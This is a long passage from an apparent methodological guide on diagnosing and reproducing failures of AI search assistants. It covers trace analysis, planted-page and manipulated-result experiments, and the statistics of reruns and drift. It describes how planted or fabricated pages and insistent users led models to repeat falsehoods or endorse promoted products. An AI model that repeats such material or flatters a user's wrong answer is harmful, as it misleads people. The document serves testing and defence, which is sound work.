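Testers can also reject a sound citation because the live page differs from the version the model read. This is another reason to date every saved copy.

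The source of an error may also go uncited, because a page read early in a run can influence later searches. For example, a forum post might give a false name for the engineer who designed the Tarn Hollow bridge. The model then uses that name in its second query, finds a genuine biography of the wrong person and cites it. The forum post caused the error, but every link in the answer leads to a respectable site. To find the post, the tester has to trace where the name in the second query came from.

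### How well a trace reveals the cause

Even with a good trace, people have to decide which step went wrong. In Kale's study of four models, two annotators examined 150 wrong answers per model about older facts and 75 about facts that had changed since the model's training. For each answer, they picked the earliest problem that was enough to explain the error. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

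Poor queries were the most common cause of errors on older facts. Bad or insufficient sources accounted for 23–40% of errors on older facts and 40–53% on changed ones. The model mishandled good evidence in only about 7–17% of cases. These figures are not exact, and at least one of Kale's three percentages for GPT-5 on changed facts must be wrong, because they add up to 106.8%. Kale also notes that the search tools don't show the ranked results or which of them went into the answer, which makes it hard to tell a bad source from a misread one.

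A separate experiment supports the idea that the models could use good evidence when they got it. Kale ran a Google search for each question about a changed fact and gave the models a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results. The four models' accuracy rose from 61–71% with their own search tools to 85–91%. But the experiment changed the search engine, who controlled the search and the form of the evidence at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

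The trace can also show that a model didn't search. On the changed facts, the models answered without searching 6–12% of the time, and none of those answers was right.

Liang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from much longer searches. They collected failed runs from eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A typical question required the model to combine several clues. The average failed run included about 37 tool calls, each of which ran searches or opened pages.

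For each run, an annotator marked the earliest critical step, which is the first decision that caused the failure. If the model had corrected that decision, a competent search could still have found the right answer. If the model's second query was "why did Tarn Hollow bridge collapse" before any page had mentioned a collapse, that query would be the critical step. If the query was neutral and the search returned the April Fools' post, the critical step would be the first one in which the model treated the joke as fact.

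The annotators also gave each failure one of six causes:

| Cause | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Settled on an answer too early, or dropped or compared possible answers badly | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a snippet or weak source without checking it | 16.5% |
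| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Guessed, with none of the other causes present | 3.0% |

One case of constraint neglect involved a trick question about the smallest cube that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. No such number exists. Early in the run, the model worked out that 1729 could not be the answer because it is not a cube, but it then gave 1729 as its answer.

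Liang and colleagues conclude that 77.2% of the failures were not retrieval failures, because only the coverage gaps involved evidence the model never found. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Anyone with a full trace can quickly check for this by searching the trace for the correct answer before blaming the search engine.

But the 77.2% figure depends heavily on the study's rules. The annotators could blame only a decision by the model, so a search engine that ranked a joke first would never count as the critical error. They also removed 431 of the 1,674 wrong answers on five grounds. One was that the search service returned nothing useful or the pages wouldn't open, since no decision by the model was to blame. So we can't use the figure to settle the dispute between those who blame retrieval and those who blame the model.

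The conflict with Kale also comes partly from different categories, since Kale would probably count many cases of unverified source reliance as source failures. Adding them to the coverage gaps brings the total to about 39%, still well below Kale's share. Task length probably explains much of the remaining difference. Kale allowed at most two searches per question, so a bad first query was hard to recover from. Among Liang and colleagues' eight models, those that made the fewest tool calls had coverage gaps in 29–33% of their failures, compared with 16–19% for those that made the most. Kale's results are therefore more relevant to one-line factual answers, and Liang and colleagues' results to long research tasks.

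AI models are still unreliable at finding the critical step. Liang and colleagues' method, SearchAuditor, has a model read each trace in three ways: freely, backward from each condition in the question, and forward. The model then compares the three diagnoses with the evidence. Using GPT-5.5, the method found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and the right cause in 54.8%. It got the cause right and the step at least approximately right in 38.1% of runs, compared with 32.9% for a single reading by the same model.

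Some of those misses may be reasonable alternatives. Only one person labeled each run, after seeing suggestions from another AI model, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed. The forward reading seems to have been particularly useful. In a test on 300 runs, replacing it with another free reading lowered the share of sound diagnoses from 40% to 35%. People who trace failures by hand may also do better if they start at the first query instead of the final answer, where the symptoms are most obvious.

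A more practical way to test a diagnosis is to use it to repair the failed run. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on a different set of questions, returned to the step that SearchAuditor had identified as the source of the failure, added its advice and let the model continue. This fixed 17.4% of the runs. Starting again fixed 9.4%, and inserting a general instruction to reconsider at the same step fixed 5.6%. The diagnoses evidently contained useful information, although most of the runs still failed.

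These traces were also far more complete than anything an outsider can get from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They included the models' reasoning, and output from the search and page-opening tools made up about three-quarters of the text in an average trace.

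## Does a planted or supplied document bring the failure back?

To find out whether a suspect page caused a failure, a tester can run the system with the page and then without it, keeping everything else the same. If the failure appears with the page and stops without it, the page is a cause under those conditions.

Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web*. They had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Six models searched these worlds to answer 587 questions, answering each question ten times with ordinary results and ten times with one plausible false article at the top of the first search's results. The software deleted the false article after each run so that it couldn't affect the next one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available.

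Adding a document also gives the model more text to read, so a careful tester tries a control document too. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several kinds of added passage. False passages relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Filler, irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods changed it by at most 6 points, except in one case where it changed by 19. For the invented bridge at Tarn Hollow, a good control would be a post of similar length from the same hiking forum about a different bridge. If that post produces just as many wrong answers, the content of the April Fools' joke isn't causing them.

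The tester can publish the document on the live web or put its text directly in the model's context. Supplying the text tests only generation, while publishing it also tests retrieval, because a search engine has to index and rank the page before the model can use it. If a published page has no effect, the tester still has to find out whether it failed at retrieval or at generation.

### The hot-dog test

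In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, based on a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the Gemini app and AI Overviews copied the text from his site almost word for word, while Claude didn't repeat it.

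Germain invented the contest, so no model could have learned about it in training. An answer that named its winner must therefore have drawn on his page or on something derived from it. But in the interview he doesn't say how many answers repeated the claim, or whether he took the page down to see if the answers changed.

He also tried a second topic, with an article about traffic officers who were good at Hula-Hooping. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for it during the recording and got an AI Overview that presented his invented officers as real. This adds only one run, but a different person did the search.

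Claude's result is harder to interpret. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the article. Claude may therefore have retrieved the article and rejected its claim when generating the answer, or it may not have retrieved the article at all. A supplied-document run, in which Claude is given the article and asked the same question, could have helped to show which happened.

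Later attempts took place after Germain's test had been publicized. Katie Notopoulos, the reporter who had eaten the glue pizza, published an article that ranked her first at a later contest in Paris, but the AI system still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though he said in the report that it was false. When Gizmodo tried Google, it got an AI Overview stating that there were no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. From ChatGPT, it got a hypothetical ranking led by the journalist Kara Swisher. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had noticed the problem, but the coverage could have had a similar effect even if they had done nothing. Either way, the topic was no longer a data void, so neither attempt repeated Germain's conditions.

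### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran a larger and better controlled experiment with 56 planted pages. They chose the false claims from 90 drafts, keeping those that seemed harmless and seemed to fall in real data voids, and put distinctive invented details in each page. The page about red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow, for example, credited the discovery to a "Prof. Benji Nato". If that name appeared in an answer, the page was almost certainly the source, even if the answer didn't link to it.

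Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics. It denied 17 of the claims and related the other six to real concepts. Three of those six answers also contained unsupported statements with no citation. A system can therefore make unsupported statements about an empty topic without any planted page, and a tester who skips this check may wrongly attribute them to the page.

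A test on the live web can also take weeks. Within 48 hours, Google had indexed the pages on the established site and those the researchers had submitted, but the researchers didn't see AI-related crawlers on the established site for ten days. They questioned the systems daily and used the answers from day 25 as their final results. Even over the last five days, the outcome stayed the same for only 66–77% of topics, depending on the system. A single check the day after publication could easily have missed a page that later had an effect.

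A planted page turned up in 156 answers (31% of the total). Of these, 144 repeated the content with a link, five repeated it without one, and seven only listed the page as a source. Among the 149 that used the content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, passed it on with neither. The 22% figure is probably the better one to compare with a user's complaint, since few people would report an answer that cast doubt on the claim.

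The three systems' similar overall rates hide a difference in where they found pages:

| System | Established site | New site submitted to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% |

The two columns cover different topics, but every system faced the same topics within each column. Gemini was twice as likely as ChatGPT to pick up pages from the established site, but only a third as likely to pick up pages from the new sites. This reversal probably comes from retrieval, since a difference in how readily the models repeat false claims wouldn't explain it. A tester who republishes a suspect page on a different kind of site may therefore get a different result for reasons unrelated to the page's content.

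A system may retrieve a planted page even if the page doesn't appear in its answer. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website sends the user's browser a log of its search queries and the addresses it retrieved, and OpenAI told them it exposes this data intentionally. In a side study of difficult questions, the logs included 229 pages that ChatGPT had cited and 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited. A tester can use such a log to check whether search never returned the planted page or returned it with no visible effect on the answer.

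The wording of the question matters too. When the researchers added phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, ChatGPT's rate rose from 28.6% to 39.3%. A tester should therefore keep the original reporter's wording, because a prompt written with the planted page in mind tends to make the failure look more common.

### Supplying the text directly

Supplying the text removes doubt about whether the search found it. It can also show that a failure depends on something other than the documents, as Pagadala and colleagues found in November 2026. They asked four open-weight models questions from the fixed corpus BrowseComp-Plus without giving them any evidence, and recorded the wrong answers. They then gave each model passages that contained the correct answer and asked again.

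The passages and their order stayed the same, and only the conversation changed. In one version there was no earlier answer. In another, the model's own wrong answer appeared as its previous reply, stated with confidence. In a further version, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with having no earlier answer:

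| Model | Model's earlier wrong answer | User insists on wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18 when its earlier mistake was in the conversation. Each question was answered only once per condition, so any single reversal may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large imbalance between losses and gains. The other three models lost few or no correct answers from the same change.

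So someone who saves every document behind a failure but omits an earlier turn of the conversation may be unable to reproduce the failure. Nemotron would often answer correctly when given only the documents, and the tester might then wrongly dismiss the report.

Pagadala and colleagues also let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 search. In some runs they placed a page with the correct answer at the top of the first results, where the model could see its title and a preview. Nemotron opened a page with the decisive information in only 38% of these runs when the wrong answer was absent from the conversation and 46% when it was present. For Qwen3.5 the figures were 40% and 36%.

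Delivering the decisive passage directly worked much better. It raised accuracy by 22.4 points for Nemotron and 51.0 points for Qwen3.5, compared with a neutral passage. Still, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. These experiments used only about 25 questions per model, so the percentages are rough.

Their pages were correct, but a model can presumably leave a false page unopened too. If a tester adds a suspect page to the search results and the failure doesn't return, the next step is to check whether the model opened it. If the model didn't, supplying the page's text directly will show what the model does after reading it.

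### When models endorse manipulated results

A tester can also edit the search results that the model receives. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested this in June 2026 on 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results, replaced one to three of the top entries with fabricated material promoting a particular product or service, and counted how often the model recommended it. They also ran each request with the original results as a baseline.

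Across the 13 models Chen, Ren and colleagues tested, the share of manipulated runs that ended in a recommendation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The top figure is close to Guerra and colleagues' 31%, but the two studies measured different things. Chen, Ren and colleagues guaranteed that the false material would appear in the first search and counted only endorsements, while Guerra and colleagues' pages had to reach the results unaided, and an answer counted even if it warned the reader. These differences in method may also be why Chen, Ren and colleagues found large differences between models and Guerra and colleagues found none overall.

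In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of one form of manipulation rose from 39% with one false source to 55% with two and 77% with three when the sources looked independent. Repeating the same source made little difference. A tester who supplies only the worst page from a failed run may therefore get a much lower failure rate than the original set of pages would produce.

It is less clear whether a tester needs to reproduce the ranking. The position of three false sources in the list had no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found much the same for agents that carry out long research tasks, which adopted a false conclusion in 66.2% of runs when the misleading results came first and 64.5% when they came last. But in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, MiniMax gave far more wrong answers when the misleading document came first. It is safer to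 keep the original order when the trace includes it.

Testers also need to decide what counts as reproducing a failure. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's first search always returned the same ten saved articles, whatever the query. The experiment counted references to misinformation articles, including critical ones. That count is a reasonable measure of attention to a source but would be a poor measure of deception. A tester investigating false advice should count the answers that give that advice.

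A low endorsement rate can also be misleading. In a smaller test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fabricated add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. But it also rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases when the search results were clean. Without the clean runs, this general suspicion would have looked like skill at spotting fakes.

### From a possible cause to the actual one

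A successful planted-page test shows that a page can cause the failure, but the original failure may have had another cause. When the glue advice reappeared in June 2024, the AI Overview cited Notopoulos's Business Insider article. If a tester had given a model the old Reddit joke and got the same advice, the test would have pointed to the wrong page.

How much a successful test proves depends on how readily the model repeats false pages in general. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the April Fools' post caused the wrong answer about the Tarn Hollow bridge. If it did, supplying the post has, say, a 95% chance of reproducing the error. If it didn't, the test may still succeed because the model repeats, say, 80% of the false pages it receives. The two possible results would change the odds as follows:

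- Success multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. The probability that the post was the cause rises from 50% to only 54%.
- Failure multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25. The probability falls to 20%.

When a model readily repeats false pages, the test is better at ruling out a page as the cause of the failure than at confirming it. If the model repeated only 5% of false pages, reproducing the failure would raise the probability that the page caused it from 50% to 95%. A tester can estimate how often the model repeats false pages by supplying several that had nothing to do with the failure.

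The remaining evidence has to come from the original run, ideally from both a trace that includes the post and an answer that shares a rare detail with the post, such as the brass band. If the trace is missing, the tester should at least check that the post was online at the time.

Results on one topic may also be a poor guide to results on another. In Guerra and colleagues' study, a page on the established site claimed that green jackets at an AI summit were coordinated political branding, and the claim appeared in all nine answers on the subject. Another page on the same site claimed that governments use 5G networks to move people to rural areas, and that claim appeared in none of nine answers. The researchers suggest that questions with a conspiratorial premise may trigger safeguards. In Chen, Ren and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the promoted product in 0.8% of the main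 manipulated runs but accepted the fabricated OpenClaw add-on in all ten cases.

None of these rates measures how often ordinary users get bad answers, because the testers created the bad pages. For a partial comparison using real search results, *SafeSearch* (2025) gave an agent 1,000 questions with and without Google Search. Search changed the yes-or-no position of 46 answers. In most of those cases, the agent became more accepting of risky treatments, often because it had retrieved unreliable sources such as personal blogs. Natural results therefore seem to change answers much less often than results designed to mislead, and some of the 46 changes may be run-to-run variation.

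### Harm to other people, and taking the page down

A planted page can reach people outside the test. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a project in which researchers published information about a made-up disease called bixonimania, and chatbots began to present it as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the planted preprints (papers posted before peer review) as legitimate sources in a journal article, which was retracted only after the hoax was discovered.

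As precautions, Guerra and colleagues avoided real people and medical advice, dropped a health claim that might have hurt someone, and didn't promote the pages. They tied their false news claims to harmless events such as trade shows, except for one nonsensical claim about acrylic nails that they linked to the Jeffrey Epstein case. But their instructions for writing the pages ruled out any notice that the content was fictional, so a stranger who found one would have seen no warning on it.

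Chen, Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all their false material inside the test software. Most reported failures are better tested this way first, especially if the answer concerned health, money or a named person. In the invented Halden kettle case, a tester can give a model the forum page privately, without publishing advice about boiling bleach.

A live page is justified mainly when the dispute is about retrieval and no private test can settle it. Even then, the false claim can be harmless, for example that the kettle's designer also built lighthouses. That would test whether the product finds and repeats an obscure page about the kettle, but not whether it repeats dangerous advice, which might trigger a safeguard.

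Taking the page down limits the harm and completes the experiment by showing whether the failure goes away. A false answer the next morning doesn't prove that the page was irrelevant, because the search index may still hold an old copy and other sites may have copied the claim. Publicity also makes the test harder. If Germain had deleted his article after the BBC report appeared, the hot-dog claim would still have been online in the coverage.

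It is therefore best not to publicize the test until the reruns after removal are finished, and to keep checking the search results until the page is gone. Guerra and colleagues took all their sites offline at the end of the study but don't report asking the questions again, so it is unclear how long the systems kept repeating the claims.

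## Does a failed rerun show that the report was wrong?

In late May 2024, while screenshots of strange AI Overviews were spreading, Google said it had seen examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", according to the New York Post (2024). Failing to reproduce an answer doesn't show that the screenshot was doctored, because a genuine answer can also fail to reappear.

A rerun may differ from the reported result because of run-to-run variation, which is the difference between runs of the same prompt made at nearly the same time, or because of drift, which is change over time in the pages, the index, the rankings or the model. A tester can measure run-to-run variation by repeating the prompt many times within minutes, and drift by making another batch of runs days or months later and comparing the two batches. Someone who runs the prompt only once, a week after the report, can't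 tell whether variation or drift caused a different result.

### Repeats within minutes

Kirsten and colleagues measured how often answers reverse. They took 209 yes-or-no questions from real chatbot conversations, such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs to have full Korean titles. They asked each question three times: at the start, after five minutes and after 24 hours. An AI judge then labeled each answer as yes, no or neither. The table gives the share of questions whose label differed from the first answer:

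| System | Temperature 0, after 5 minutes | Temperature 0, after 24 hours | Default, after 5 minutes | Default, after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search optional | 9% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, always searches | 16% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| AI Overviews | 17% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

Waiting a day usually made little difference, so most of these reversals are probably run-to-run variation. However, the researchers kept only questions that were unusually hard to settle, those for which another model put the chance of "yes" between 40% and 60%. Answers to clearer questions should reverse less often.

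The version of GPT-4o with optional search seldom used it for general questions like these. Its answers still changed 9% of the time at temperature 0, so an answer can evidently reverse without any change in the retrieved pages.

AI Overviews and the GPT-4o version that always searches have no temperature setting, so their "default" columns are a second set of repeats. In that set, the wording of the AI Overviews changed far more over a day than over five minutes, with a Jaccard word similarity of 0.19 after 24 hours and 0.50 after five minutes. Google, or the commercial service that collected the results, may sometimes have returned a stored answer to the quick repeat. If so, repeats made too close together can make a system look more stable than it is. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a paper on measuring AI search, recommends that researchers state whether their repeats were live runs,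 cached snapshots or reused outputs.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, repeated each prompt many more times. In July 2026 they sent 200 prompts that call for a list, such as a request for robot vacuum recommendations, to the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran each prompt on each system 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States, which produced 60,000 responses. A batch of 50 typically took three to seven minutes.

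Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Answers several minutes apart were as similar as answers seconds apart, so drift doesn't explain the difference. Even for Gemini, which had the most exact repeats, only 0.062% of pairs matched word for word. A tester who reruns a prompt therefore usually won't get the exact sentence shown in a screenshot, even if nothing has changed.

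The amount of variation depended mainly on the individual prompt, and a prompt's topic and wording predicted it poorly. A tester therefore has to measure variation on the reported prompt and can't use a figure from a similar one.

The tester also has to use the product named in the report. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in all 200 answers, while Perplexity didn't list it in any of its 100. Someone who saw Kambala in ChatGPT and checked with Perplexity would have got 100 failed reruns, even though ChatGPT named it every time.

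A rerun can also appear to fail because the wording changed slightly, so retyping a question from memory is a bad way to check an AI Overview. Grossman and colleagues measured the effect of their cosmetic edits, such as an added question mark, with rank-biased overlap, which scores the similarity of two source lists from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of each list. For AI Overviews, the score was 0.69 between two runs of the same query and 0.49 between the original and edited queries, a drop of about 29%. The drop was about 14% for ordinary Google results and 4% for Gemini.

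### How many clean runs it takes

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p) to the nth power. This gives the following figures:

| True failure rate | Chance that 1 run shows nothing | Chance that 10 runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 1% | 7 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
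| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

A single clean rerun is very weak evidence that the report was wrong. Ten clean reruns are better evidence, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. After 59 clean reruns, the upper limit is just under 5%.

A reported failure may be too rare to show up in a few reruns. People post the answers that shock them and ignore the rest, so a screenshot can be the worst result of thousands of searches. If 10,000 people ask a question and 0.1% of the answers are wrong, about ten people will see a wrong answer. A tester would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

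The same arithmetic can help with a suspected forgery. Suppose a tester thinks a screenshot is equally likely to be fake or genuine, and that a genuine failure would occur in 5% of runs. Ten clean reruns lower the probability that it is genuine from 50% to 37%. If a genuine failure would occur in 35% of runs, ten clean reruns lower it to about 1%. Failure to reproduce an answer is therefore a serious objection to a claim that a system always gives it, but a weak one to a claim that it once did.

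Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day for estimating how often AI systems mention a brand, and at least eight for tracking sources. Those numbers suit marketers better than people investigating failures, because eight runs have about a two-in-three chance of missing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that the advice comes from a small set of Swiss queries, each repeated at most ten times, and recommends repeating until the margin of error is narrow enough for the purpose. The tester should choose that margin in advance, since stopping at the first failure or after a satisfying string of clean runs would bias the result.

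The number of runs needed also depends on the claim. For example, a report may claim that a chatbot usually recommends a certain product first. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs nearly always identified the most frequent first item if it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was ten points or less, eight runs identified it only 51% of the time and 25 runs only 60%. In a close case, it is better to report how often each item came first than to argue about which one the chatbot really recommends.

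These limits apply only to the system at the time of the rerun. Even 299 clean runs in June put no limit on the failure rate in May unless the tester has reason to think nothing relevant changed in between.

### Repeats after days and months

To measure drift, a tester needs two batches, each with its own repeats. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a formula to compare two AI systems that works equally well for two dates:

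drift = (average similarity within batch 1 + average similarity within batch 2) ÷ 2 − average similarity between the batches

Suppose the average source similarity is 0.40 among runs in a May batch and 0.36 among runs in a June batch, which gives a mean of 0.38. If the average similarity between May runs and June runs is also 0.38, the difference is zero and there is no sign of drift. If it is only 0.15, the difference is 0.23, and something has changed. The tester can shuffle the date labels many times and recalculate the difference to see how large a value chance alone could produce.

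Schulte and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. They sent 32 German-language prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity on most days between January 24 and March 20, 2026. Right afterward, they ran each prompt up to ten times on each system and compared runs no more than 24 hours apart. The average Jaccard similarity of the cited sources was almost the same in both tests:

| Topic | Consecutive days | Within 24 hours |
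|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Selling a home | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Phone and internet plans | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Compared with the second column, the first gives little sign that anything important changed from one day to the next, though on its own it would look like rapid drift. The comparison isn't exact, since the repeats came from a different week and left out runs with no citations.

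A cited page can also change while the list of sources stays the same. To detect this, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) saved a checksum, a short code that changes if the text does, for each cited page. The study sent sets of 200 shopping queries to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT daily for nine days. It also ran one set every ten minutes for about four hours, too briefly for many pages to change. The cited pages were largely stable, so most of the variation came from the AI systems. However, a checksum can't detect a change in the search engine's ranking.

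The daily runs also show that a source's absence from one run means little. Among the websites Gemini cited for queries about running gear, 713 appeared on only one of the nine days, while 146 appeared on all nine. Sielinski points out that a site absent from one sample may still appear in the next.

Drift matters much more over longer periods. Kirsten and colleagues assembled 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping, current trends and general topics. They sent nearly all of them to Google twice, about two months apart, in the summer and early fall of 2025. For AI Overviews, only 18% of the pages appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

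Those figures include run-to-run variation, because each date had only one run per query. For a rough baseline, Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment and found similarities of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. The drop from 0.66 to 0.18 is far too large to be run-to-run variation alone, even allowing for the different queries and dates, so most of it is probably drift.

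Jaccard similarity slightly understates the chance that any one page survives. If two source lists are equally long and have a similarity of J, the share of the first list that survives in the second is 2J ÷ (1 + J), which is about 31% at 0.18 and about 62% at 0.45. So a page that an AI Overview cited in July had very roughly a three-in-ten chance of still being a source in September. A tester who returns after two months will probably find the page behind a failure missing, even if nobody has fixed anything.

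### When the sources change but the answer doesn't

A new set of sources doesn't necessarily mean a new answer. In Kirsten and colleagues' two-month comparison, the answers covered about as many of the relevant topics as before, though they may not have made the same claims. A tester therefore can't use the turnover in links to estimate how much the answers changed.

The gap can be very wide for systems that write long reports. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day. The median similarity between two reports was 0.12 for the things they named, such as companies and hacking groups, but just over 0.01 for their citations. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports might share one or two. The reports agreed most on countries and hacking groups and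 least on security products and techniques. This was one prompt on one system, but it suggests that a failure involving a well-known name may recur with entirely different citations.

Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws only on Reddit posts, seems to behave differently. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent it 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of answers to the same question used exactly the same posts, and 89.6% of those pairs also had nearly identical wording. When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs had wording that similar, although the answers usually remained close in meaning.

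Goyal and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation in Reddit Answers comes from retrieval. Reusing stored answers would produce a similar pattern, but Goyal and colleagues say each answer is newly generated. If they are right, a tester whose rerun fails should first check whether it retrieved the same posts. For questions from smaller communities, reruns retrieved the same posts only 24.6% of the time.

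*Ask Again*, by contrast, reports that the lists from two ChatGPT runs had an average rank-biased overlap of only 0.82 even when the runs reported the same search query and cited the same websites. The average was 0.77 when the query was the same but the websites differed, so citing the same websites made little difference to the overlap.

The two results may be compatible, because Goyal and colleagues had a list of the posts behind each answer, while Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could compare only websites. Two runs can cite different pages on the same site or read pages they don't cite. ChatGPT may also write with more randomness than Reddit Answers does. Someone testing ChatGPT therefore can't assume that answers with the same citations used the same evidence, or that the model caused the difference when answers citing the same websites differ.

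### A failure that fades while the model stays the same

In the invented Halden kettle case, about 45% of live runs retrieved the forum page with the bleach tip. Those runs failed 75% of the time and the others 2.5%, which made 35% overall. Suppose that a month later, newer pages about kettles have pushed the forum page down, and only 5% of runs retrieve it. The new failure rate is:

(0.05 × 0.75) + (0.95 × 0.025) = 0.061

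The failure rate has fallen from 35% to about 6%, although the model is still just as likely to repeat the tip when it appears in the search results. A tester who makes ten runs now has a 53% chance of seeing no failures. With 40 runs, that chance is 8%, and the most likely result is two or three failures.

Forty runs in each month are enough to detect the drop. If 14 runs fail in the first month and 2 in the second, chance alone would put 14 or more of those 16 failures in the first month less than once in 1,000 times. Ten runs in each month are too few, because even if three of the first ten fail and none of the second ten do, three failures scattered at random over 20 runs would all land in the first ten about 11% of the time.

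The tester can't tell from the counts alone why the rate fell. Traces would help, since only about two of the 40 new runs should include the forum page, compared with about 18 before. But two runs are too few to show whether the model still repeats the tip. To find out, the tester can give the model the saved documents from the original run again. If about 30 of 40 answers still recommend bleach, the model's behavior hasn't improved, and the failure will return whenever the page ranks highly again.

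### How a report changes its own reruns

Publishing a report can change the search results. An article about a strange AI answer usually quotes both the question and the answer, so it closely matches the original query. Once a search engine indexes the article, people who repeat the question may get an answer drawn from the article instead of from the page that caused the failure.

Roytburg compares the glue-on-pizza loop to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s. Pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on so many websites that the biography became the top result for that phrase. The journalists who wrote about glue were not trying to manipulate search results.

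Coverage can revive an error, as it did with the glue, or introduce a new one, as with the surname Grok gave. It can also correct the answer. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), described Thomas Germain's hot-dog test and went up at 7:01 one morning. At 10:42, an anonymous reader posted the answer they had just gotten from Grok. Grok called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, explained that the contest was fake, and listed some of the outlets that had covered the stunt, including Schneier's blog.

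This run, like the later attempts by Notopoulos and Gizmodo, came after the hoax had been explained online, so it can't show whether Grok would have repeated the original page's claims before then.

Germain had also edited his article during the test. The chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke, so he added a line saying "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which version of the article each answer came from.

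A tester with good traces can partly separate the effect of coverage from other changes by sorting the reruns according to what they retrieved. Suppose a newspaper writes about the false claim that the Tarn Hollow bridge collapsed, and a tester then makes 40 runs:

| What the run retrieved | Runs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's story about the error | 25 | 0 |
| No coverage of the error | 15 | 5 (33%) |
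| All runs | 40 | 5 (12.5%) |

The overall failure rate has fallen well below the original 30%, but the rate among runs without the story has not. The system still seems to have the problem, and the coverage makes it appear less often. This is only suggestive, because 15 runs is a small sample and the runs that missed the story may have used different search queries.

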